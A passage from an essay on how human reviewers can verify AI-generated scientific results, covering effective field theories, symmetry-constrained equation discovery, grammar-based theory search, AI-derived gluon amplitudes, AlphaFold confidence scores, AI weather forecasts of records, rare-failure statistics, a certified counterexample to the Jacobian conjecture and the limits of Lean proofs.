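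The same reader cannot work out the mass of a proton from this line by hand. A proton contains two up quarks and a down quark, whose masses add up to about 1 per cent of the proton's mass. Nearly all the rest comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside it. Physicists normally calculate such effects as a series in powers of α_s, which works well when α_s is 0.12. At the energies that matter inside a proton, α_s is so large that each correction can be as big as the one before. The reader would find it equally hard to see from the Lagrangian that quarks never appear on their own.

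Physicists instead divide space and time into a grid and calculate the mass on supercomputers. In 2008 they reproduced the masses of the proton and several similar particles to within a few per cent. To check that result, a reviewer has to examine the program, the grid and the statistical errors, none of which appear in the Lagrangian.

Chiral perturbation theory describes how protons and pions, which are lighter, behave at low energies. Manohar points out that physicists know the underlying theory, quantum chromodynamics, but cannot derive the constants of the low-energy theory from it by hand. They usually fit the constants to experiments, although they have begun to calculate them numerically. The low-energy theory contains no quarks or gluons, and physicists used it in 1966 to predict how pions scatter, before anyone had written down quantum chromodynamics.

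A short theory is therefore easy to read and inspect, but its consequences may still be hard to check. With the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose, for example, people who had checked every term of a theory would still have to check the AI's answers separately.

### Why short laws exist at all

Shalyt and colleagues suggest *separation of scales* as one possible explanation for why physics has any short laws despite these difficulties. When a system behaves differently at widely different sizes or energies, scientists can often describe its behavior at one scale with a few constants and ignore the details of the others.

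Physicists can calculate hydrogen's main energy levels, for example, from only the electron's mass, the strength of the electric force and the proton's charge. They can ignore the quarks and gluons because the atom is about 60,000 times as wide as the proton. The proton's mass changes the result by only about one part in 1,800, and its magnetism and size matter only in more precise calculations. The short law is the first part of a longer one whose later terms are small.

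The details that scientists ignore may still affect the constants. Manohar considers fixing the strength of the strong force at very high energies and calculating everything else from there. The mass of the proton then depends on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, raised to the power 2/27. Doubling the top quark's mass would make protons, and therefore steel, about 5 per cent heavier. But engineers can design a bridge without knowing that top quarks exist, because they measure the density of steel directly.

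When the scales are close together, there is no good place to stop adding terms. In the last column of the table above, where E is 0.9Λ, a term of dimension 10 is still more than half as large as one of dimension 4, and with three generations there are two million terms of dimension 10. Shalyt and colleagues cite electrons in solids as a case where scientists often cannot separate the scales. They say that accurate predictions without a clear explanation may be the best that AI can offer in such subjects.

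### Field equations from a 1.4-second video

Sparse methods have nevertheless recovered field equations from real data when researchers first used symmetry to shrink the library of candidate terms. For example, an equation for a single field φ might be built from φ and its first and second derivatives in space. Products of up to two of these ten quantities make 66 terms. If no direction in space is special, only eight combinations remain. One of them is ∇²φ, which adds the second derivatives along the three axes with equal coefficients.

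In *Learning hydrodynamic equations for active matter from particle simulations and experiments*, Supekar, Song and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to active matter, whose parts use energy to propel themselves. They used 1.4 seconds of a published video of about 2,200 microscopic beads rolling along a channel, driven by an electric field. They blurred each bead's position over 45 micrometres, about nine times the bead's width, to get a smooth density ρ and velocity v.

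They then worked out which terms could appear. Beads do not appear or vanish, so every term in the density equation had to describe beads flowing in or out. Every term in the velocity equation had to rotate with the system. The beads do not favour left or right turns, so the researchers removed the terms that would. Thresholded regression on the remaining terms gave

∂ρ/∂t = −0.95 ∇·(ρv)
∂v/∂t = d₁v + d₂ρv + d₃|v|²v + d₄∇ρ + d₅(v·∇)v

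In the first equation, the density falls wherever more beads leave than arrive. In the second, the first three terms set the speed at which the beads settle, the fourth pushes them away from crowded areas, and the fifth describes how the flow carries its own velocity along. The table compares the results with earlier values.

| Quantity | From the video | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the density equation | −0.95 | −1 (theory) |
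| Typical speed of the beads | 1.21 mm/s | 1.20 mm/s |
| d₄ | −1.62 mm²/s² | −5.0 ± 2.0 mm²/s² |
| d₅ | −0.67 | −0.7 ± 0.1 |

Three of the four values agree well with the earlier estimates. Supekar and colleagues call their d₄ "slightly less negative" than the earlier estimate, but it is only a third as large and lies outside the stated range. The earlier measurements also come from the same group of experiments as the video, so the predictions for new conditions are better evidence. The video showed only one average density, but the equations correctly predicted how fast the beads move at others. They also predicted that beads in a square container would form a large vortex crossed by shock waves, which other experimenters had already observed.

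The library also had to include the right symmetries. If only the beads' motion relative to one another mattered, d₅ would be −1, but it has a different value because the surface beneath the beads affects how they move. Building that extra symmetry into the library would have wrongly forced d₅ to −1.

The experiment also avoided some difficulties of particle physics. The camera recorded the beads' positions and motion, so the researchers did not have to choose among versions of an unseen field. The patterns were much larger than the beads, so terms with many derivatives should contribute little, and the researchers could leave most of them out beforehand. They also checked that rapid fluctuations made up a quickly shrinking share of the data, which suggests that a smooth equation without random terms can describe the motion. An overseer could ask for the same check before accepting any equation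 of this kind.

Supekar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulation of 12,000 particles that swim in curves and gather into vortices. The library for the particles' average direction had 19 terms, and the regression returned a series of equations of increasing length, the shortest with three terms. When the researchers simulated the short equations, the motion either became unstable or formed no lasting vortices. They chose the shortest equation that produced lasting vortices. Preferring few terms helped here, but only in choosing among equations that had already produced the right behaviour in simulation.

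Golden, Grigoriev and colleagues (2022), in *Physically-informed data-driven modeling of active nematics*, applied a similar method to protein filaments that molecular motors drive along a boundary between oil and water. Researchers had disagreed about the right equations for such systems. *Data-driven discovery of active nematic hydrodynamics* (2022) notes that earlier models each assumed a different selection of the terms that symmetry allows. Golden and colleagues sorted the possible terms into libraries by symmetry and found nine equations, all of which follow from three. Two of the three contain no rates of change over time, so standard SINDy could not have found them.

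None of the three equations contains a term for the stiffness of the filaments, although the usual models do. But Golden and colleagues had to leave out the areas around defects, points where the directions of the filaments do not fit together, because the images there were unreliable. The filaments bend most sharply in those areas, and the researchers say stiffness may matter there. Since the defects control how the whole pattern moves, a reader who took the three equations to be complete might dismiss a term that the full theory needs.

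## Can symmetry and consistency rules replace shortness as the constraint?

A Lagrangian can be long even if the instructions for writing it are short. To specify the Standard Model, a physicist lists the particles and their charges, names the gauge symmetries, and says to include every term up to dimension 4 that those symmetries allow. The list fits in a small table, while the full Lagrangian fills a page or more. Raising the limit to dimension 6 adds 3,045 terms but changes only one number in the instructions.

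An overseer could therefore ask an AI system for the list of particles, symmetries and rules, and have software generate the terms of the Lagrangian. A person would then inspect the list instead of the Lagrangian. This also avoids one problem with counting terms, which is that rewriting a field can turn three terms into five without changing the particles or symmetries.

### A grammar for theories

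Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, built a system called ALBERT that works this way. It writes a theory as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of about 200. These include tokens for symmetries, types of interaction, and the spin, charge or mass of a particle.

After each token, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, when the sequence must state how a particle responds to the strong force, the grammar allows only three answers: not at all, as quarks do, or as gluons do. Every finished sequence is therefore a properly formed theory. The grammar allows more than 10⁵⁰ theories, even with at most ten kinds of matter field.

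ALBERT chooses among the allowed tokens with a transformer of 25 million adjustable numbers, which the researchers trained in three stages:

1. **Grammar.** A program generated 100,000 theories by picking allowed tokens at random, and the transformer learned to predict each next token. It never saw any physics papers, so it could not have memorised the Standard Model from them.
2. **Consistency.** The transformer wrote theories in batches of 64 and earned rewards for passing three checks. The theory's symmetries had to survive quantum effects, its forces had to be weak enough for the usual calculations to work, and it could not contain new charged particles light enough for earlier experiments to have found. A further reward favoured batches of dissimilar theories. Within 15 rounds, more than 95 per cent of the theories passed.
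3. **Data.** In ten rounds of 32 theories, software calculated the mass of the W boson from each theory that passed. The reward rose as the result approached the measured value of 80.447 ± 0.042 GeV. (A proton has a mass of just under 1 GeV.)

The whole process took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

The researchers gave ALBERT the particles known before 1990, which left out the top quark, the Higgs boson and the tau neutrino. The 320 theories from the last stage yielded six with different structures, and all six contained a quark with the top quark's charges. In the best one, which Alexander and colleagues identify as the Standard Model, the top quark had a mass of 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV and the Higgs boson 146.9 ± 17.4 GeV. The modern values are 172.5 and 125.2 GeV.

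### How much ALBERT had to discover

The check on symmetries provided much of the constraint. A quantum effect called an *anomaly* can break a gauge symmetry, and the theory's probabilities then no longer add up to 1. To avoid this, certain sums over the particles' charges must be exactly zero. One is the sum of the cubes of the hypercharge Y, a quantity related to electric charge, with the sign reversed for right-handed particles. (Handedness describes how a particle's spin relates to its motion.) The table shows this calculation for the heaviest family of particles in the Standard Model. Each quark counts three times because it comes in three varieties, or "colours".

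| Particles | Copies | Y | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed top and bottom quarks | 6 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| Right-handed top quark | 3 | 2/3 | −32/36 |
| Right-handed bottom quark | 3 | −1/3 | 4/36 |
| Left-handed tau and tau neutrino | 2 | −1/2 | −9/36 |
| Right-handed tau | 1 | −1 | 36/36 |
| **Total** | | | **0** |

Without the right-handed top quark, the total would be 32/36. Similar arithmetic gave physicists good reason to expect a top quark long before its discovery in 1995.

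Alexander and colleagues say that this requirement rules out a theory without a top quark, but that depends on how the theory arranges the other particles. If the left- and right-handed versions of the bottom quark have the same charges, and those of the tau do too, their contributions cancel and no top quark is needed. Physicists considered theories without a top quark in the early 1980s and abandoned them because of how bottom quarks decay. The anomaly check would not have stopped ALBERT from proposing such a theory.

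The two masses are weaker evidence of discovery than the charges. A heavier top quark raises the predicted W mass and a heavier Higgs boson lowers it, so one measurement cannot determine both. Even if the Higgs mass were known, the top mass would be uncertain by about 7 GeV, because each extra GeV of top mass adds only about 0.006 GeV to the W mass. The smaller figure of ±5.0 GeV is the spread in the best-fitting masses across 100 runs of the search program, so it measures how consistent the program was rather than how well the data determine the masses.

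The researchers also supplied a lot of the physics. They gave ALBERT the Standard Model's gauge symmetries, the charges and masses of the known particles, and the permitted types of interaction. The vocabulary has a token for the value that the Standard Model's Higgs field takes in empty space. The W mass came from a 2002 compilation, so the test does not recreate what physicists knew in 1990.

ALBERT also kept the preference for short theories. Alexander and colleagues say that the reward "disfavors unnecessary field content", and the vocabulary includes tokens for theories that are too long or have too many interactions or parameters. Some such limit is necessary because symmetry does not restrict the number of particles. Any additional family with the same charges as the one in the table would add zero to every anomaly sum. The preference for shortness now applies to a theory's ingredients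 instead of its terms.

### From a theory to its predictions, and back

To calculate the W mass, ALBERT translates its tokens into a Lagrangian and passes it to two established programs. SARAH derives the rules for calculating with that Lagrangian, and SPheno uses them to calculate masses and other measurable quantities. A mistake in any of these steps would give a wrong prediction, even if the written theory looks correct.

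Other programs calculate how particles too heavy to produce would affect experiments at lower energies. Physicists call this *matching*. Suppose two light particles interact by exchanging a heavy one of mass M, which couples to them with strength g. In suitable units, the exchange contributes

g²/(M² − E²) = (g²/M²) × (1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …),

where E is the energy of the collision. Each term on the right corresponds to a term in the effective field theory, and matching gives its coefficient.

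Matching by hand is slow for a realistic theory, but software now does much of it. Anisha and colleagues report that a program called Matchete calculated the coefficients of the dimension-6 terms, including the first quantum corrections, for a supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model with about 100 parameters.

Working backwards from low-energy effects to the heavy theory is harder because different heavy theories can have the same effects at low energy. If experimenters can measure only the first term above, they learn only g²/M². A particle with g = 1 and a mass of 1,000 GeV gives the same value as one with g = 2 and a mass of 2,000 GeV. The second term would distinguish them, since it is four times as large for the lighter particle.

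*From the EFT to the UV* (Guedes and Olgoso, 2024) describes a program called SOLD. A user can enter the charges of some heavy particles and get the resulting coefficients, or name a coefficient and get the kinds of heavy particle that could produce it. In the simplest calculations, the list of possible new particles is finite, with 48 entries according to *Computing Tools for Effective Field Theories* (2023). With the first quantum corrections, the list becomes infinite, because some of these corrections restrict only the combined charges of several heavy particles. SOLD therefore gives a finite set of conditions that the particles must meet instead.

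Guedes and Olgoso tried this on a measurement from the Belle II experiment, in which particles called B mesons decayed into a kaon and two neutrinos 5.4 ± 1.5 times as often as the Standard Model predicts. SOLD listed eight particles that could each produce, through quantum corrections, one of the coefficients needed to explain the excess. Only two could also produce a second needed coefficient. One of those gave coefficients with the wrong relative sign, and the researchers found no reasonable way to make the other's effects large enough. They then looked for a second particle to add to one that already produced some of the right coefficients, and found nine possible pairs. The calculation took about six minutes.

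A reviewer could use such a program to see how many rivals an AI system's explanation has. If a system explained the Belle II result with one of the nine pairs, the reviewer could ask what rules out the other eight. *LHC EFT WG Note* (2022) notes that measuring several coefficients and their correlations helps distinguish heavy theories. But a program can list only the rivals it was built to consider. SOLD, for example, leaves out new force-carrying particles when it calculates quantum corrections. The Belle II excess may also be a statistical fluke.

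### Long calculations with one-line answers

Software can also work out the consequences of a theory that physicists already accept. Here the AI system does not have to guess the rules, and the answer is sometimes very short. The classic example is the formula that Parke and Taylor found for collisions between gluons. It covers the case where two gluons, r and s, have negative helicity, meaning that they spin in the opposite sense to their motion, and all the others have positive helicity. (By convention, physicists treat every gluon as outgoing.) Apart from constants, the amplitude for n gluons in a given order is

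A = ⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩ … ⟨n1⟩).

Each ⟨ij⟩ is a number calculated from the momenta of gluons i and j, and in ordinary space-time it is zero if the gluons move in the same direction. Adding a gluon adds one factor to the denominator, whereas the number of diagrams in the usual calculation grows faster than exponentially.

A reader can test this formula in the case where the last gluon has positive helicity and its energy approaches zero. By a general theorem, the amplitude must then approach the one for n − 1 gluons, multiplied by ⟨n−1, 1⟩/(⟨n−1, n⟩⟨n1⟩). Dividing the formula for n gluons by the one for n − 1 gives exactly this factor, because everything else cancels.

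Textbooks usually give the amplitude as zero when only one gluon has negative helicity and the calculation leaves out quantum corrections. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, 2026) found an exception when every ⟨ij⟩ is zero but the gluons' momenta differ in other ways. The exception requires complex-valued momenta, or a space-time with two dimensions of space and two of time.

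The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the model GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case where one gluon decays into the rest. It then spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

A = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × the product, from m = 2 to n − 1, of (s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)).

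Each s is the sign, +1 or −1, of a quantity calculated from the momenta. In s(1, 2…m), that quantity combines gluon 1 with the total momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor in the product is therefore −2, 0 or 2, so the result is −1, 0 or 1. With three gluons, the formula is ½ × (s(2,3) + s(1,2)).

An internal OpenAI model then produced a proof in about 12 hours. The physicists spent another week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

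They also checked that the amplitude behaves correctly when a gluon's energy approaches zero and when the gluons are reordered. The reordering checks only require certain sums of amplitudes to cancel, so the old answer of zero would pass, as would the new formula multiplied by 10. The low-energy check is stronger because it links each amplitude to the one with one gluon fewer, and physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is not zero. The strongest check used the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds larger amplitudes from smaller ones and determines the answer completely.

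Two of the paper's five authors work for OpenAI, so outside checks are useful. Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, recalculated the three- and four-gluon amplitudes and found similar amplitudes in a large class of related theories. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, extended the amplitudes to a theory with more symmetry and recovered the known result for three particles. They did most of the calculations with Anthropic's Claude and confirmed all of them themselves. Their paper builds on the gluon result more than it tests it. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara and colleagues' own follow-up, finds similar amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

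In this work, the checks could settle whether the formula was correct because it only had to follow from the theory of gluons, which was fixed. No experiment was needed, and none could measure these amplitudes directly, since they vanish in ordinary space-time. For ALBERT's theories, the corresponding calculations give only each theory's predictions, which experiments then have to test.

### What an overseer gains

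Machines can check a theory's symmetries and charges in far less time than a person would need to read it. This eases the bottleneck in checking AI-generated science, because experts no longer have to spend time on theories that contradict themselves. But a theory can pass these checks and still be false.

| Check | What passing it shows | A false theory that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge invariance | Every term respects the stated symmetry | Electromagnetism with an electron twice as heavy as the real one |
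| Anomaly cancellation | Quantum effects do not break that symmetry | The Standard Model with a fourth family of heavy particles, which data on the Higgs boson have ruled out |
| Limiting cases | The theory agrees with an established one where it should | The Standard Model with an extra particle too heavy to affect any experiment so far |

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that passed the tests of symmetry, consistency and shortness. It combined the Standard Model's three gauge symmetries into a single larger one, SU(5), fitted each family of particles into two groups, and had a shorter list of ingredients than the Standard Model. It also predicted that protons decay, and in the 1980s experimenters ruled out the simplest version because they did not find the decays it predicted.

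An overseer also has to trust the software that generates the terms and predictions. One way to test it is to compare programs that use different methods. Guedes and Olgoso, for example, recalculated the simplest coefficients and found full agreement with an earlier list. Programs that share an assumption can still agree and be wrong.

Another risk is that the grammar leaves out the right theory. ALBERT's grammar excludes SU(5), whose symmetry is too large, and excludes any term above dimension 4. The second limit rules out Fermi's theory of the weak force, which was correct at the energies physicists could reach at the time. Alexander and colleagues suggest adding higher-dimension terms, which would further increase the number of possible theories.

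A wrong rule is harder to fix when it seems too obvious to question. Until 1956, most physicists assumed that the laws of nature were the same in a mirror. A grammar written in 1955 would probably have included that rule and so excluded the correct theory of the weak force. Consistency checks might not have exposed the error, because every theory the grammar produced could have passed them.

Shalyt and colleagues see a similar limitation in proof assistants, which derive conclusions from fixed axioms and cannot detect when an axiom needs replacing. They propose a system that would adopt "temporary axioms", work out their consequences and revise them if they contradicted one another or the data. Nobody has built such a system for fundamental physics. In the meantime, an overseer could ask which experiments support each rule in a grammar. Asking this about mirror symmetry would have exposed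 the problem that Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out in 1956, which was that no experiment had tested it for the weak force. Within months, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested it and found that the weak force violates it.

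## Can a result be checked when nobody can state it briefly?

An overseer can check a particle theory from a short list of ingredients, but nobody has such a list for the shape of a protein. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them. Small details anywhere along the chain can change the whole shape, so scientists can't ignore them the way they can ignore quarks when studying hydrogen atoms. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids but doesn't give a human-readable rule.

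People can check some results of this kind without understanding them. They can compare predictions with new measurements, test whether a mathematical object has the properties it should have, or have a computer check every step of a proof.

### Blind tests of protein structures

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Research groups receive only the sequences and submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. Nobody can train a network on unpublished answers, which rules out the recall that inflates scores on textbook equations.

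*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that in CASP16, the 2024 round, the entrants as a group did not get the overall fold of any domain wrong. (A domain is a part of a protein that folds on its own.) They still had trouble with incomplete sequences, irregular stretches of chain and proteins that change shape when they bind to something. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 beat its predecessor on the easier proteins but not on the harder ones. Groups whose experts intervened by hand often got better structures than the software alone, according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*.

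AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, which estimates how closely that part will match experimental results. The scores help biologists decide which predictions to trust when they cannot follow how AlphaFold made them. The CASP16 assessors found that AlphaFold 3's clearest improvements were in estimating confidence and in picking the best of several candidate structures.

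AlphaFold 3 gave confidence scores below 0.5 out of 1 to its prediction for the stem of C1q, an immune protein, and the low scores were a useful warning. The stem is a bundle of 18 chains, six each of three types. *A Collagen Triple Helix without the Superhelical Twist* compares the prediction with a structure measured by electron microscopy. The real bundle is narrow at one end and wide at the other, but AlphaFold 3 predicted a tube of even width. It also lined the chains up wrongly, so bonds known to join them could not form.

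The researchers also tried an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an input to see how the output changes. When they supplied three chains of each type instead of six, AlphaFold 3 built a smaller bundle. Because it built a bundle from either number, they could not use it to determine how many chains belong together. A stronger test would also change the real system, for example by replacing the same amino acid in the laboratory and in the network's input, then comparing the results.

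A high score is less informative than a low one if the protein is unlike those in the training data. *Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* warns that the score derives from the training data, and that AlphaFold 3 occasionally predicts plausible structures that do not exist and performs poorly on proteins that have several shapes or no fixed shape.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

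AI weather models such as GraphCast learn from several decades of weather data and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations stay the same when temperatures break records. An AI model might do well in ordinary weather but fail in weather more extreme than any in its training data.

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that GraphCast and two other AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much. The errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. The leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, did better.

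Two evaluations from October 2026 dispute the conclusion that AI models cannot handle unprecedented weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI models in the earlier test each gave a single forecast. Suppose that 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely tomorrow and the local record is 41 °C. A network that has learned to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 39 °C. If researchers look only at days when the record is broken, they will find the forecast 3 °C too low every time, even though no other single number would have a smaller average squared error across all days.

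Forecasters avoid this problem with an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. In the example above, half the forecasts in a good ensemble would exceed the record, which means a 50 per cent chance that the record is broken. Researchers can then check whether the ensemble is *calibrated*, meaning that events it forecasts with 50 per cent probability happen about half the time.

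*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction, over land in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. The last two columns of the table are for forecasts three days ahead, and the final column uses the Brier score, which penalises both missed records and false alarms.

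| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed, divided by records forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

Records happened about one and a half times as often as the physics ensemble predicted. The corrected version missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but it predicted about 39 per cent more records than occurred. An ensemble that forecast a record everywhere would miss none, so reviewers have to count false alarms as well as misses.

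Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on forecasts up to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles predicted record heat and cold better than the physics ensemble at almost every lead time. Their advantage for record wind shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts extended further ahead.

Some of these results depend on which data researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. They used different main reference datasets, both of which combine observations with a weather model instead of recording the weather directly. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models. Wessel and colleagues did,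 however, confirm their main result with weather station readings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) adds that studies also define extremes differently. A 2024 study of the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind, for example, found AI models slightly ahead.

Weather that sets a local record is also not always new to the network. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London passed 40 °C for the first time. Every forecast the physics ensemble made three and a half days earlier was too cool. But such heat is common in southern Spain, so a network could have learned about it there. Forecasting local records is harder than forecasting ordinary weather, but probably easier than forecasting in a climate several degrees warmer than any in the training data.

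### Why a thousand successes can miss a rare failure

Suppose reviewers test a network on 1,000 cases chosen at random and it gets them all right. If it fails on a share λ of all cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − λ)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, this is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

The overall failure rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 0.3 per cent, but the failures could all be of one kind.

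Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a rare kind, such as record heat, and that the network fails on it every time. The chance that the test contains no such case is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

A network that fails on every rare case therefore has better than a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. The reviewers would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one rare case. To show with the same confidence that the network fails on fewer than a tenth of the rare cases, it would have to succeed on 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent. Finding 29 rare cases by random selection would take about 29,000 cases.

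Weather makes the problem worse because the cases are not independent. One heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points for several days, so thousands of data points may come from only a few events. If the tests all come from conditions in which the rare kind of case cannot occur, even a million successes provide no evidence about it.

Reviewers can test a result better by withholding whole conditions from the training data instead of random cases. When testing predictions of planetary orbits, for example, they could withhold the outermost planets. The network then has to predict cases unlike those it was trained on, although the test still covers only the conditions that somebody thought to withhold.

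A network's own estimates of uncertainty need the same treatment. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) write in *Introduction to the VERaiPHY Initiative*, a guide to statistical standards for AI in physics, that a narrow range of uncertainty is useful only if somebody can show it is calibrated. Calibration on common cases does not guarantee calibration on rare ones. The physics ensemble's forecasts, for example, were further off for record heat than for ordinary hot days.

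Grosso and colleagues also argue that fundamental physics needs more than accurate prediction. A network could reproduce all the data from an experiment and implicitly contain the evidence for a new particle, but physicists would not learn about the particle until somebody expressed the result as a theory. Accurate predictions can also come from false premises. Shalyt and colleagues note that ancient and medieval scholars described the bending of light accurately while holding wrong theories of vision.

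Some uses also require predictions of a different kind from those tested. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that the orbit-predicting transformer of Vafa and colleagues would not help send a rocket to the Moon. The transformer could still have passed a blind test on any number of ordinary solar systems, because none of them would have included a rocket firing its engine.

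### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some mathematical results come with a *certificate*, an object that lets someone confirm the result without following how it was found. The cap set that FunSearch produced is one example. Another appeared in July 2026, when an AI system disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to a point in the same space. The Jacobian determinant of such a map gives the factor by which it changes the volume of a tiny region. If this factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens any region. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can then undo it. That would be impossible if the original map sent two different points to the same place, because the second map could send that place back to only one of them.

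观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the counterexample came about. On the evening of the World Cup final, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested looking for one to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge gave the task to the model Claude Fable and posted its answer the next day. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

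P = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
R = x(5 − 3u − x²z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map doubles every small volume and turns it into its mirror image. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

A reader can check the first point almost at a glance. For the second, xy = −3/2, so u and 3u + 1 both equal −1/2. This gives

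P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
Q = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
R = 5 + 3/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes longer by hand, but algebra software can work it out almost instantly. Checking the result doesn't require trusting Claude or knowing how it searched.

The counterexample was easy to check but puzzling at first. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) writes that it looked like a "massive miracle". The determinant of such a map could have up to 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must vanish. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Other mathematicians soon explained it geometrically, and the day after Alpöge's post, Tao published a version of the explanation with fewer apparent coincidences.

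The certificate settled the question in three or more dimensions but left it open in two. An explanation may help with the two-dimensional case, because mathematicians can use it to ask which parts of the construction need a third dimension, which is hard to do from the formula alone.

Certificates are most useful for claims that something exists. If Claude had searched for a counterexample and found none, that would not have proved the conjecture. Certificates are also less conclusive in natural science. A chemist can confirm that an AI-designed catalyst works without knowing how the AI found it, but the test involves measurement error and applies only to laboratory conditions.

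### What Lean checks

Mathematicians need a proof to show that no counterexample exists, and AI systems now write proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error in one. The other two relied on a construction from that manuscript.

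About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, but none of the three with the error did. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and it rejects the proof if a wrong sign breaks a step.

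A person still has to read the theorem that the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

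Lean would never accept a proof of that false statement, but a mistake can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If a definition describes something that cannot exist, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about it. In the same way, it is true that every square circle is made of gold, because there are no square circles.

The code may also prove less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that Lean had checked the whole result.

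Reading the statement can take a lot of work if its definitions are new. The company Axiom has used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. A person would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the code states the right theorem. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

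### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier statement to check, although its proof is enormous. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude. There was no paper, only Lean code, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

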